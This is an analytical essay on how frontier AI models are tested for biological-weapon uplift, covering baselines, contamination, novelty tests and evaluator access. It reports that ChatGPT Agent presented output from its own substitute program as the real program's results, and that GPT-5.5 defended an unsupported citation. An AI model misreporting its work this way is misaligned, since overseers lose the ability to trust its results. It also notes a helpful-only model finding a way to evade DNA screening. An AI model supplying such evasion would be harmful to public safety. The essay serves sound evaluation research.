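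This result is weak evidence in either direction. With only about 25 people in each arm, the study could detect only very large effects. OpenAI also gave the experts a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse requests, while the students used a version that could. The larger gain among experts may therefore reflect the version of the model rather than their expertise. OpenAI acknowledged that the higher completeness scores may partly reflect the length of AI-written answers, since people who search the web do not write down every detail they find. Participants also found published laboratory information more easily than OpenAI had expected, so web search alone was already a strong baseline for tasks of this kind.

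OpenAI again used questions and rubrics it had designed with Gryphon when it evaluated GPT-4o later in 2024. The GPT-4o system card describes three groups, one using the internet, one using GPT-4o, and one using a research version that did not refuse. OpenAI rated GPT-4o's biological risk as low. By the time it evaluated o3-mini, OpenAI was relying mainly on the model's own answers to the long-form questions, though seven experts also spent a week using the model to work on them.

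Without a control group, someone has to remove searchable questions in advance. Ackerman and colleagues designed the benchmark for bacterial threats to keep a prompt only if ordinary search tools could not answer it. Gryphon tried to achieve the same through the kind of question it wrote for the multiple-choice test. OpenAI later provided a partial check by running its deep research agent on the Gryphon test with and without web access. The agent scored 72 per cent with browsing and 68 per cent without, so the web helped only a little. This suggests that few of the answers were easy to look up, though some may still be on the web, since the model might have learned them in training.

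Strict filtering also has a drawback. Much of the help a model can give a novice is collecting scattered public information, explaining it and putting it in order, and a set with no searchable questions would miss this. OpenAI designed the GPT-4 study around this ability, and Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that a model that finds or combines such information far faster than a person could is itself a source of uplift. It is therefore best to use the filtered questions to judge rare knowledge and to test the more ordinary kind of help with people, who can show how much time and confusion the model saves them.

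### Taking a human baseline

Evaluators give the questions to human experts to learn whether a score of 70 per cent is remarkable or poor, but "expert level" can refer to several numbers.

OpenAI reports two expert baselines for the Gryphon multiple-choice test. The "consensus" baseline is 80 per cent, presumably the score of the answers that most of the experts agreed on. The expert at the 80th percentile scored 63 per cent. The deep research agent scored 72 per cent, well above a very good individual but below the experts as a group. OpenAI's 80 per cent threshold for GPT-Rosalind-6 on its Gryphon test probably comes from the consensus baseline. If so, that model's score of 78.3 per cent was just below the experts' combined score but far above what most of them could achieve alone. A lone attacker has no panel to consult, so the individual baseline seems more relevant to misuse by novices.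 OpenAI's choice of the higher figure makes the threshold harder to reach.

The same model can do well against one baseline and badly against another. OpenAI took 108 multiple-choice questions from ProtocolQA, a test published by the research organisation FutureHouse, and made them open-ended. Each question describes a laboratory procedure containing a serious error and asks how to correct it. OpenAI had 19 scientists with doctorates answer them. Their median score was 42 per cent and their consensus score 54 per cent, while the deep research agent scored 28 per cent. The agent's good result on the Gryphon test was therefore not enough to show that it could replace an expert in the laboratory.

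SecureBio's experts often answer only some of the questions, usually because the rest lie outside their field. This is fair to the experts but makes the comparison with models less exact. In the report on GPT-5.5, the only expert to beat the model on World-Class Bio, SecureBio's test of very rare knowledge, had answered two questions. Readers can learn little from a percentile unless they know how many questions each person attempted. *ABC-Bench* recommends specifying human baselines precisely, which for VCT would include who took part, how long they had and whether they could use the web.

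The number of questions in VCT varies between sources. OpenAI counted 350 SecureBio virology questions in early 2025, SecureBio counts 322 in VCT, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 279, of which 172 need images. Experts scored 21.1 per cent on the remaining 107, which are text-only. SecureBio may have withdrawn or kept back the missing questions. Two scores with the same label may come from different questions, so a developer should state which version it used.

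Experts scored only 21.1 per cent, so either the questions test knowledge that few virologists have or some of the official answers are wrong. Later models score much higher, which is mild evidence that the answer key is right, because a model that hadn't seen the key would be unlikely to reproduce arbitrary mistakes in it.

Baselines also go out of date. For o3-mini, OpenAI asked 46 biologists to compare the model's long-form answers with the best answers that experts, using only the internet, had written for the GPT-4o evaluations. Reusing those answers meant that OpenAI didn't have to recruit a new control group, and it kept the baseline fixed at what people could do without AI. But a baseline is of little use for ranking models once they have all passed it. By mid-2026, SecureBio had found that GPT-5.6 Sol beat every human expert on all four of its knowledge tests.

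### Keeping the questions out of the model

A test loses its value if the model has seen the answers. Evaluators call this contamination, and it can happen when questions or answers enter the training data or when the model finds them online during the test. Finding them online became a serious problem once models could browse the web. OpenAI saw this in computer security tests built from public hacking competitions. With web access, the deep research agent solved 29.6 per cent of professional-level challenges at the first attempt. When OpenAI excluded the attempts in which the agent had found hints or solutions online, the figure fell to 17.7 per cent, and the apparent benefit of browsing disappeared.

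OpenAI treats the Gryphon multiple-choice test and the SecureBio virology questions as uncontaminated because nobody had published them. It treats two published biology tests, BioLP-Bench and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, as contaminated, though browsing raised scores on them by only two or three points. A gain that small rules out contamination through browsing, but the model could still have learned the answers in training.

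SecureBio's published principles list several protections that it says it applies to all its assessments. It adds canary strings, which are distinctive sequences of characters, to its question files. If a file leaks, a developer can search its training data for the string and remove the file, and an evaluator can search for the string online. The method fails if someone copies or rewrites a question without including the string. SecureBio also forbids companies to train on any part of its evaluations. It withholds the solutions to tests it runs privately and reports only overall scores, so that developers cannot work out which questions their models got wrong.

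The holdout set is the protection that does not depend on the developer's cooperation. SecureBio keeps some tasks of each evaluation to itself and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on the rest. If the shared questions have leaked, a model should do better on them than on the held-out ones. SecureBio still has to send the held-out questions to the model to test it, and when the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer could in principle record the questions, though not the answers. The more often an evaluator uses a holdout set, the less certain it can be that the questions are still secret.

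### An illustration: how large a gap reveals a leak

The figures in this example are invented, though the total is close to the size of VCT. Suppose that an evaluator has shared 250 questions and held back 70, and that a model answers about half of each group correctly. Even without a leak, the two scores will differ somewhat by chance, because one group will happen to contain more questions that suit the model. The standard error of the gap, which measures how much it typically varies for this reason, is

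√(0.5 × 0.5 / 250 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 70) ≈ 0.068, or 6.8 percentage points.

By statistical convention, a gap counts as evidence only if it is at least about twice its standard error, in this case about 13 points. If a model scored 55 per cent on the shared questions and 45 per cent on the held-out ones, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Now suppose a leak has let the model memorise the answers to 50 of the 250 shared questions. It would have answered about half of those correctly anyway, so memorising them adds 25 correct answers and raises the shared score by 10 points. The evaluator would miss this leak about two times in three. A holdout set of this size can detect wholesale copying, but it gives little protection against a partial leak.

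Most of the uncertainty comes from the small holdout set. Even if the evaluator divided the 320 questions equally, the gap would have to reach about 11 points to count as evidence. For a five-point gap to count, each half would need about 770 questions, more than twice as many as VCT has in total. The requirement may be higher still, because the formula assumes that the questions are independent. Questions that depend on the same skill, which Ackerman and colleagues suspect are common, provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

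Running a test many times does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. SecureBio runs its knowledge tests at least ten times and gives GPT-5.5's score on VCT as 52.0 per cent, plus or minus 0.3. That margin must mainly reflect how much the model's answers vary between runs, because the choice of 322 questions would by itself produce a standard error of up to 2.8 points. OpenAI acknowledges that its own confidence intervals treat the question set as fixed and can therefore be too narrow.

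A more promising method is to compare the model's score gap between shared and unshared questions with other models' gaps. If models that could not have seen the shared questions score equally well on both groups, the groups are probably of similar difficulty, and a gap in the suspect model is stronger evidence that it saw the shared questions. If all models show the same gap, the shared questions are easier. Only someone who can run the whole set on several companies' models can make this check.

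### Who should own the set

This is one of the main differences between a private question set that one developer commissions and a set that the evaluator owns and runs for everyone.

| | Commissioned by one developer | Owned by the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Gryphon's multiple-choice test for OpenAI | SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test |
| Who sees the questions | The developer and the firm that wrote them | The evaluator, and developers for the shared part |
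| Who has the answers | The developer and the firm | The evaluator, if it runs the test itself |
| Who could train on them | The developer, using questions and answers | A developer, using shared questions without the official answers and in breach of its agreement |
| Who can compare models | The developer, but usually only with rivals' released models | The evaluator, across all the companies it tests |

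With the commissioned set, the preparedness team can look at individual answers to find out whether a low score comes from ignorance, a refusal or a technical fault. Few people hold copies, so a public leak is less likely. But nobody outside the company can tell whether the developer has kept the questions away from the staff who train its models. OpenAI calls its Gryphon set uncontaminated because it has never been published, but that addresses only leaks outside the company.

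A suspicious score is easier to detect when the evaluator owns the question set. SecureBio's public dashboard covers more than three years of models from nine companies, and SecureBio runs each evaluation with the same settings for every model. If one company's model suddenly did much better on the shared questions than on the held-out ones, SecureBio could compare its results with those of rival models.

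Owning a question set does not guarantee that it stays secret. A developer that licenses one of SecureBio's evaluations and runs it in-house needs the questions and a way to mark the answers. OpenAI reported its own results on SecureBio's virology questions for both o3-mini and deep research. Secrecy is best protected when SecureBio runs the test, keeps the solutions and returns only a total score.

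An evaluator-owned question set is better for scores that influence a release, because a developer that trained on the questions would risk being found out. Developers still have good reason to keep private sets for frequent checks during training. OpenAI could make its Gryphon test more credible without publishing it. It could pay outside biologists to write more questions of the same kind, then have an evaluator that also tests its competitors keep the new questions and answers.

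## Testing for novelty

A private question set can show whether a model has seen the answers before, but not whether it could devise something unpublished. That ability matters most in the strongest models. OpenAI's Critical threshold and Anthropic's CB-2 threshold mainly concern new weapons, for which no answer key exists.

### Two meanings of novelty

Evaluators use "novelty" to mean two abilities. Unseen knowledge is the ability to answer a question whose answer the model cannot have read, and invention is the ability to produce a new idea or design that would work. Suppose a biologist knows from unpublished experiments why a strain of yeast grows slowly in her laboratory. She can test unseen knowledge by asking a model for the reason, and can mark the answer at once. To test invention, she could ask for a strain that would grow faster than any existing one, but she would have to build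 it to find out whether the model was right.

OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench tests models on laboratory procedures they have not seen. According to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card, scientists with doctorates wrote up 52 procedures they had used themselves, and had to change several steps in any that came from a publication. They then wrote three questions about each procedure, in which someone makes a realistic mistake and the experiment fails. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 48.0 per cent correctly, above OpenAI's threshold of 36.4 per cent, which was the 80th percentile of 12 experts. On ProtocolQA, which uses published procedures, Sol scored 43.5 per cent, below the 54 per cent threshold. If Sol depended on having read a procedure, it should have done better on the published ones. The comparison is loose because the two tests differ in other ways, but it suggests that Sol can reason about procedures it has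 never seen.

A model could do this very well and still be far from the novel-weapons thresholds, which mainly concern helping or replacing experts, who can already read the literature. Experts need a design that works and the judgement to abandon the many that don't. A model that proposes a hundred original designs without knowing which are feasible helps them little, because each one could take months to try. A test of invention therefore has to measure both whether an idea is new and whether it would work.

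### World-Class Bio

SecureBio wrote World-Class Bio to test knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. Its 96 questions cover subjects such as experimental design, inference from one species to another, and specialised biological mechanisms. The model answers in its own words, and a grader scores the answers against a rubric that lists what a correct answer must and must not contain.

A test question can require rare knowledge that has already been published. In its July 2025 system card for ChatGPT Agent, which can search the web, OpenAI reports that SecureBio tested the model on ten World-Class Bio questions. SecureBio chose questions that depend on a thorough literature search, such as those whose answer appears in only one publication. The agent answered four correctly, while the older o3 model averaged 1.5 over ten runs. At least part of World-Class Bio therefore tests whether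 a model can find and understand an obscure paper. That ability could help an attacker, but it does not require inventing anything, and a model with web access can look up the published answer during the test.

The scores in this table come from OpenAI's GPT-5 card, SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card. The scores for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 exclude the questions the models refused, about 16 per cent of the total.

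| Model | World-Class Bio score (%) | Reported plus-or-minus |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47.6 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.2 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 63.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.2 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release checkpoint | 53.2 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.5, as cited in the GPT-5.6 card | 59.7 | none |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.3 | none |

OpenAI's card gives GPT-5.5 a score of 59.7 per cent, but SecureBio's earlier report gives 53.2 per cent. SecureBio's summary of the GPT-5.6 Sol tests puts Sol about nine points above GPT-5.5, which agrees with OpenAI's figure. Measured from SecureBio's earlier figure, the gain would be 15 points.

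The harness probably didn't cause the difference, because Sol scored 68 per cent both with and without Codex, OpenAI's harness for coding agents. Refusals explain at most part of it. The checkpoint refused 4.9 per cent of the time, and excluding those attempts would raise its score to about 56 per cent. Even if SecureBio had counted every refusal as correct, the score would have been only 58.1 per cent. OpenAI may have improved the model between the checkpoint and the release, or SecureBio may have changed its grader or some of the questions. The difference remains unexplained, so it is unclear whether Sol improved by nine points or 15.

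### The margin of error

World-Class Bio is a small test. If graders mark each of 96 questions right or wrong and a model gets about half of them right, the standard error from the choice of questions is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 96) ≈ 0.051, or about 5 percentage points.

The same model could easily score five points higher or lower, and occasionally ten, on a different set of 96 equally difficult questions. Five points is an upper estimate, because giving partial credit or averaging over runs in which the model's answers vary would reduce the difference somewhat.

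SecureBio's plus-or-minus of 0.6 for GPT-5.5 is far smaller because, like its margin on VCT, it must mainly reflect variation between runs. SecureBio does not define the figure. OpenAI defines the plus-or-minus for the 2025 scores as the standard deviation across ten runs, which was between 2.6 and 4.1 points for World-Class Bio. If 0.6 were also a standard deviation, the model's total would typically have varied by only about half a question between runs, which seems implausibly little. The figure is more likely the standard error of the average, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. With ten runs, a standard error of 0.6 implies a standard deviation of 1.9 points, much closer to the 2025 figures.

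The five-point error matters less when two models answer the same questions, because an easy set is easy for both. The error in the comparison depends instead on how many answers changed. A nine-point gain on this test is about eight questions. Suppose Sol got ten questions right that GPT-5.5 got wrong, and two wrong that GPT-5.5 got right. The standard error of the gain is roughly the square root of the number of changed answers, divided by the number of questions (96). That is 3.6 points, so the gain would be reasonably good evidence of progress. If those counts were 19 and 11, the net gain would be the same, but the standard error would be 5.7 points and the improvement could be luck.

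Outsiders cannot tell which of these is closer to the truth, because SecureBio publishes only overall scores. It could also publish how many answers changed in each direction without revealing anything about particular questions.

### An unpublished study as an answer key

SecureBio's scientists also question models directly. For GPT-5.5, three scientists with doctorates spent a total of about 22 hours talking to two pre-release checkpoints. According to SecureBio, the three had a combined 36 years of practical experience in virology and microbiology. They wanted to find out how readily the model would answer dangerous questions and how far its knowledge extended.

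One exchange came close to testing invention. Given samples and a research aim, the model proposed a series of experiments that largely matched an unpublished study scientists had already carried out. SecureBio then gave the model two figures from the study, and the model interpreted them correctly and more completely than GPT-5.4 did.

The comparison has two advantages over an ordinary question. The study had not been published, so the model could not have repeated it. The testers could also compare the proposal with experiments that trained scientists had already decided were worth the time and money, instead of relying only on their own opinion of it.

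But this was a single case, and a model that succeeds only a third of the time has a one-in-three chance of passing a single trial. SecureBio does not say how many similar exercises its scientists tried. The person who compared the plan with the study apparently knew that a model had written the plan, and no second judge assessed the match. "Largely" is also vague enough that the match may have been judged generously. The samples and the aim may have strongly suggested certain experiments, in which case a competent postdoctoral researcher might have proposed the same ones.

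A more basic problem with using an unpublished study in this way is that a brilliant plan none of the scientists had thought of would count as a mismatch. The closer the model's plan is to what they did, the more conventional it probably is. The method can therefore show that a model plans research like a trained scientist, which SecureBio also concluded from its other conversations, but it cannot show that the model surpasses one. This is a serious limit for CB-2, where the comparison is with world-leading specialists.

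Evaluators could make the test much stronger by collecting 20 or so finished but unpublished studies on harmless subjects and asking both the model and several human scientists to plan each one from the same materials. Judges would then assess the plans without knowing who had written them. The evaluators could also ask the model to predict the results before showing it any figures. Predictions are easier to mark than plans, and marking them does not penalise originality. With 20 studies, the standard error would still be about 11 percentage points, but the result would be far more informative than one success. The main drawback is that each study is useful only until it is published, so evaluators would need a steady supply from working laboratories.

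During the same 22 hours, the model also made occasional claims that the paper it cited did not support, and it defended one such mistake until a tester pointed it out. Its refusals made it hard for two of the experts to find the limits of its knowledge in their own areas of virology.

### Expert probing arranged by developers

A developer can avoid the problem of refusals by giving experts a helpful-only model. For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI brought in biosecurity and chemistry experts from Signature Science, an organisation that does national security work in the life sciences. The experts designed scenarios in which the model might help create a new biological threat, and rated its answers against OpenAI's thresholds. They rated no conversation as Critical. The model was good at combining published work on modified and new threats, but it gave no significant help beyond existing resources in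 designing threats that were at once novel, feasible and dangerous.

This campaign tested invention directly, and the experts judged feasibility as well as originality. But OpenAI does not say how many conversations they held, so we can't tell how much the absence of a Critical rating proves. If none of 30 conversations were rated Critical, the true rate could still be as high as about one in ten, at 95 per cent confidence. An attacker with a stolen or jailbroken model could try hundreds of times, although they would also have to recognise which answer was good.

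OpenAI also invited seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only version of ChatGPT Agent. On average, they rated its success on the tasks they attempted at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it could help graduate students considerably, but it also made mistakes that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars. This panel and OpenAI's panel for GPT-5 mainly concerned how much the models would help people with less expertise. Both bear on the High threshold, and neither is a substitute for the Signature Science campaign.

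OpenAI has not consistently tested whether its models can produce new designs. In February 2025, it listed six biology and chemistry tests for its deep research agent, none of which concerned new designs. In July, the ChatGPT Agent card reported the Signature Science campaign. A month later, OpenAI listed five biology tests for GPT-5, and again none covered novel design. OpenAI considered GPT-5 near the High threshold, so it may have seen little need to test for the Critical threshold. But without repeated campaigns, nobody can tell how quickly models are approaching that threshold.

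Anthropic, by contrast, at first used SecureBio's "creative biology" questions. Its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 already included both a creative biology test and probing by experts, which Anthropic calls red teaming. In a later card, Anthropic added an uplift trial on creative biology. For Claude Mythos Preview, it dropped SecureBio's automated questions because expert red teaming had superseded them, according to *SecureBio*, a page in the same notes as *CB Threat Models*.

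Experts can follow up on a promising answer, so they come closer to testing what CB-2 requires. But a verdict from a panel that one developer assembled for one model is much harder to compare across companies than a score on SecureBio's questions. Anthropic could have kept the questions for comparison while relying on the experts to make the decision.

### The evidence behind recent ratings

OpenAI now relies mainly on automated tests to decide whether a model reaches the Critical level in biology. In its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI assumes that designing a new pathogen is an important bottleneck, and it uses three harmless design tasks as a substitute for doing so. It considers the results together with red teaming and outside testing.

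| Test | What the model does | Indicative threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | Basis for marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viral shell packaging | Predicts how well variants of a virus used in gene therapy assemble | Rank correlation of 0.600 | 0.529 | Experimental data |
| Protein binding | Finds the one protein among five similar designs that binds to its target | 30% | Below threshold | Unpublished experimental data |
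| DNA design | Designs DNA to which certain proteins bind strongly | Beats a free design program 90% of the time | Below threshold | Other computer models |

The company Dyno Therapeutics developed the packaging test. The model receives 5,000 examples with known results and has to rank 1,000 others. The score is the rank correlation between the model's ranking and the experimental one, where 1 means perfect agreement. A simple method using a freely available protein model scores 0.288.

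On the packaging test, Sol scored almost exactly the same as GPT-5.5 (0.528), but on World-Class Bio it scored at least eight or nine points higher. This is some evidence that knowledge and design ability do not improve together, and a good reason not to treat a knowledge score as a sign that a model is approaching Critical. The packaging scores may also be similar because the test measures data analysis more than biology, or because the 5,000 examples limit how well any method can do.

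The protein-binding test is the most ingenious of the three because it uses new designs but can still be graded against known results. Someone has already made the proteins and measured whether they bind, but has not published the results. Only one candidate in each group of five binds, although standard prediction software rates all five highly, so a model has to detect something that the software misses. OpenAI has used the same test for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, an earlier version of its biology model.

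Still, choosing among five designs is easier than producing one. Only the DNA task requires the model to create something, and it uses a computer model, which may be wrong, in place of an experiment. OpenAI also chose the thresholds itself, drawing on a survey of 20 independent experts for protein binding and DNA design. It describes the packaging threshold as preliminary. Passing all three tests would not prove that a model could design a weapon, and a model that failed them might still help an expert use specialised design software.

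SecureBio tests that last possibility with ABLE, a set of nine tasks in which an AI agent plans and carries out a protein design with such software. The GPT-5.5 checkpoint refused so often that SecureBio could draw few conclusions. SecureBio reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did better than any earlier model on every task it attempted, but refused the highest-level planning. ABLE has the same weakness as OpenAI's DNA task, because it uses computer programs rather than experiments to estimate whether the finished design would work.

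Anthropic relies more on people to test for novelty. At least 12 experts gave Claude Mythos Preview a median uplift rating of 2 out of 4, according to the *Section 2* page of the same notes. The model saved them meaningful time but did not consistently offer new insights. *CB Threat Models* reports that in Anthropic's uplift trial on catastrophic biological scenarios, no participant produced a plan that expert graders considered both credible to carry out and highly dependent on the model's help. The model tended to suggest complicated approaches over practical ones and could not reliably distinguish workable ideas from unworkable ones.

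These faults matter because a team without world-leading specialists would need the model to supply that judgement. But a median is a poor summary for this purpose, since five of the 12 experts could have given ratings of 3 or 4 and the median would still be 2. If the highest ratings came from the experts who knew most about a particular kind of threat, those ratings would deserve more weight than the rest.

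Anthropic has since become less confident. In June 2026, it decided that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The growing doubt probably reflects a real improvement in the models, because Anthropic had made the wording of CB-2 more demanding only weeks earlier. Anthropic also placed Claude Opus 5 below CB-2. In September, it reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", because the model fell short of replacing the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

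MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and found that this verdict depends mostly on the model's failures in red teaming. The model had not shown the strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice that CB-2 would require. The newest automated CB-2 test that MCNAIR knew of, on designing RNA sequences, dated from May. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic lists that test and one on packaging viral shells, a task that OpenAI also uses. If both companies used Dyno Therapeutics' data and the same settings, their scores could be compared directly, which is rare for developers' results on a design task.

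Relying on failures in red teaming is risky when the verdict is close, because the model may have failed for lack of ability or because the experts had too little time or did not know how to get the best out of it. Automated tests are easier to repeat with more attempts and better tools, but they are further from the real danger. Developers should use both and investigate if they disagree. For example, a model that did badly with the experts but passed the design tests might need a better harness or more patient users.

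### Who should test for novelty

Outsiders have the best material for these tests. University laboratories and biotechnology companies constantly produce unpublished results, more than any preparedness team could generate. A developer can buy such data, as OpenAI may have done for its protein-binding test, but as with question sets, it is safer for an outside evaluator to keep the answers. Even the questions can reveal an unpublished study, so the laboratories will want assurances. OpenAI says it already retains no data from outside testers who need that protection.

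The developer has the helpful-only model, and a novelty test without it may mostly measure refusals. When SecureBio assessed GPT-5.5, refusals kept two of its experts from exploring their own specialities. For GPT-5.6 Sol, its scientists put questions to a "railfree" version, SecureBio's term for a helpful-only model. SecureBio concluded that this version gave experts meaningful uplift on tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, but still needed human input because its judgement was limited. The second assessment comes much closer to the evidence that a decision about Critical or CB-2 requires.

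Neither developers nor outside evaluators can build a dangerous design to see whether it works. Causing biological harm requires physical work, so SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that dangerous ability will probably emerge gradually, without a single clear line. For the most worrying designs, evaluators can only have experts judge them on paper, and plausibility can be an unreliable guide. In OpenAI's protein-binding data, four of the five proteins in each group are rated as plausible by the software but do not bind.

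Evaluators could find out how far to trust expert opinion by testing the experts as well. A panel would first judge the model's designs for harmless proteins or viruses used in gene therapy, and a laboratory would then build them. If the panel could predict which designs worked, its opinion of a dangerous design would deserve some trust. If it often dismissed designs that worked, its dismissal of a dangerous one should not reassure a developer much. The panel would also need to see the model's full working, not only its final answer. OpenAI reports that when ChatGPT Agent could not install a design program during SecureBio's tests, it wrote a substitute and presented the output as the real program's results.

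An outside evaluator should run this panel and choose its members, with help from developer staff who know how to elicit the model's best performance. The developer can also run automated design tests during training, and a sudden improvement would be a reason to call in the panel early.

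## Running the tests on an unreleased model

Before a release, only the developer has the model, and its preparedness team can test any version. An outside evaluator has to ask for the right version, information about it, time to test it, and often help with the harness, which is the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. If any of these falls short, the model will usually look less capable than it is.

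### Which version of the model

Developers use filters to block dangerous questions and answers, and they also train the model itself to refuse. Switching off the filters leaves the trained refusals in place, so an evaluator who wants to see the model's full ability also needs a helpful-only version, which hasn't been trained to refuse. Testing a model "without safeguards" could mean switching off only the filters or also using a helpful-only version.

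According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, access to the model varied by tester. The US institute CAISI received two checkpoints (versions saved during development), one close to the planned launch version and one that refused fewer requests. UK AISI had a similar pair for its cybersecurity tests. For SecureBio, the card mentions only that OpenAI had switched off the filters. OpenAI gives no reason for the difference. CAISI found no broad increase in biological capabilities relevant to national security over a helpful-only version of GPT-5. That is reassuring, but the card reports it in one sentence, without scores.

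In its published principles, SecureBio asks for two versions of the model. One should be as close as possible to the product, to show what users will get. The other should have no filters or safety training, to show what someone could get by defeating the safeguards. SecureBio promises to say in its public report if it considers its access insufficient.

A checkpoint can also be out of date. SecureBio tested versions of GPT-5.5 that differed slightly from the one OpenAI released, and planned to repeat its tests on the released model. Giving evaluators more time can make this problem worse, because the developer may keep changing the model while they work.

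### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels, each combining access to the model, information about it, and time. The levels are meant to let developers and evaluators state precisely what an evaluator received.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
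|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Questions and answers only ("black-box"), but including checkpoints, a helpful-only version, the model's written reasoning, and a switch for the filters | Topics in and excluded from the training data, the model's standing instructions, assertions about internal test results, a description of the safeguards | At least 20 working days |
| 2 | Also training the model further on the evaluator's own data, and seeing how likely the model was to choose each word ("grey-box") | Also the settings of the released product and a detailed account of the developer's test methods | At least 20 working days |
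| 3 | Also the calculations inside the model ("white-box") | Also full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 working days |

The 20 days come from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which considers that period appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators usually get less than level 1. Charnock and colleagues conclude from developers' and evaluators' public reports that outsiders mostly have black-box access, limited information that they often cannot verify, and days rather than weeks. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had given outsiders more than 20 working days, but they acknowledge that they could count only published arrangements, so some private ones may be more generous.

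SecureBio's access to GPT-5.5 fell below level 1 in two respects. It lasted at most six working days, from 2 to 9 April 2026, and it did not include a helpful-only model.

Evaluators with too little time tend to rely on tests they already have. According to Charnock and colleagues, three weeks or less is usually too short to design new methods, build software for a particular model or repeat a failed test. Extra information also doesn't help much if nobody has time to read it. Deeper access can partly make up for a short deadline. An evaluator who can see how likely the model is to choose each answer to a multiple-choice question needs fewer repeated runs to estimate the score. The saving is probably smaller for models that reason at length before answering, because their reasoning differs from run to run.

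The argument for going beyond level 1 is that questions and answers can miss abilities that a model does not readily display. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) compares black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope. The comparison fits some purposes, such as detecting a model that deliberately does badly, better than it fits measuring ability. If a model gives correct advice on a failed experiment, the evaluator has already seen the ability and learns little more by examining the model's internal calculations. For biology evaluations, training the model further is more useful than examining those calculations. A developer may have filtered dangerous topics out of the training data, and an evaluator who can train the model on those topics can test how easily an attacker with a stolen copy could restore the missing knowledge.

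Deeper access also increases the security risk. Charnock and colleagues warn that outsiders could use it to work out details of a model's design, and that an evaluator with several clients might accidentally pass know-how from one to another. Tlaie and Farrell add that remote evaluation creates a risk of theft or tampering. They consider testing on the developer's premises preferable but not yet feasible. The 2026 paper, however, argues that controlled connections to the developer's servers already make level 2 achievable.

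For biological tests of a closed model, a helpful-only version and several more weeks of testing would probably help more than access to the model's internals. The helpful-only version and the extra time both belong to level 1, and both would have helped in testing GPT-5.5.

### What refusals hid in GPT-5.5

Refusals barely affected the knowledge tests. GPT-5.5 refused nothing on SecureBio's virology test, VCT, and its refusal rate was at most 0.1 per cent on two related SecureBio tests, which cover molecular biology and dangerous pathogens. It scored 52.0 per cent on VCT and was the first OpenAI model to beat every expert who had taken the test, though Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done so earlier. The way SecureBio treated refusals therefore does not affect its conclusion that the model had expert knowledge of practical virology.

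The agentic tests are harder to interpret. SecureBio's ABC-Bench has three tasks: designing DNA fragments that a laboratory can join together, designing fragments that DNA suppliers' screening would not recognise, and programming a laboratory robot. GPT-5.5 did at least as well as GPT-5.4 on all three but set no record. It refused, wholly or partly, in 23 per cent of its attempts at the screening task.

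The human baseline for these tasks is low. *ABC-Bench* reports that biologists with programming experience, who had up to five hours per task, averaged 33 per cent on fragment design, 22 per cent on screening and 20 per cent on the robot task. The scoring may have favoured them slightly, because SecureBio corrected simple formatting errors in their programs before marking them. It lists the same kind of error among GPT-5.5's faults. If it did not correct the model's errors too, the model's lead over the experts is larger than the scores show.

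Refusals interfered most with ABLE, SecureBio's protein-design tasks. In the planning task, GPT-5.5 stated a refusal in every run. In the ABLE runs without refusals, it performed about as well as leading models, but there were too few of these runs for a firm comparison. Refusals also limited the manual assessment. SecureBio found that the model mostly gave high-level direction and withheld practical detail, but this doesn't show what it could have told someone who got past the refusals.

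SecureBio had the opposite problem when it tested the safeguards. On BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts that a model should either refuse or answer, GPT-5.5 refused fewer of the harmful prompts than GPT-5.4. But SecureBio had tested GPT-5.4 with its filters on and GPT-5.5 with them off, so it could not tell whether the newer product would be less safe. An evaluator needs to test at least two versions of a model, one without filters to measure its ability and one with filters to measure how well they protect against misuse.

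### What the helpful-only GPT-5.6 Sol added

Two months later, SecureBio had several checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol, including a launch candidate and a helpful-only version of it. For each test, OpenAI's system card gives the score of the strongest configuration SecureBio reported.

| Test | GPT-5.5 (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol, strongest configuration (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 52.0 | 53.5 |
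| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 56.2 | 60.0 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 64.7 | 68.4 |
| ReproBAIT | 82 | 85 |

ReproBAIT measures how well an agent can rebuild a published AI tool for biology from the scientific paper that describes it. The 85 per cent score came from the helpful-only model. The gains are modest, and choosing the best of several configurations slightly exaggerates them. OpenAI also ran its own set of 350 SecureBio virology questions and obtained 55.5 per cent. That is close to SecureBio's VCT score, which is some reassurance that neither organisation made a serious mistake in running the questions.

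The two versions differed most on a harder form of the DNA screening task. The launch candidate refused the task outright, as other leading models with safeguards had done. The helpful-only version got the highest score so far. According to SecureBio, it reliably found a known method of evading one commercial screening program, although the method would be inconvenient for an attacker to use. Testing only the launch candidate would not have revealed this ability.

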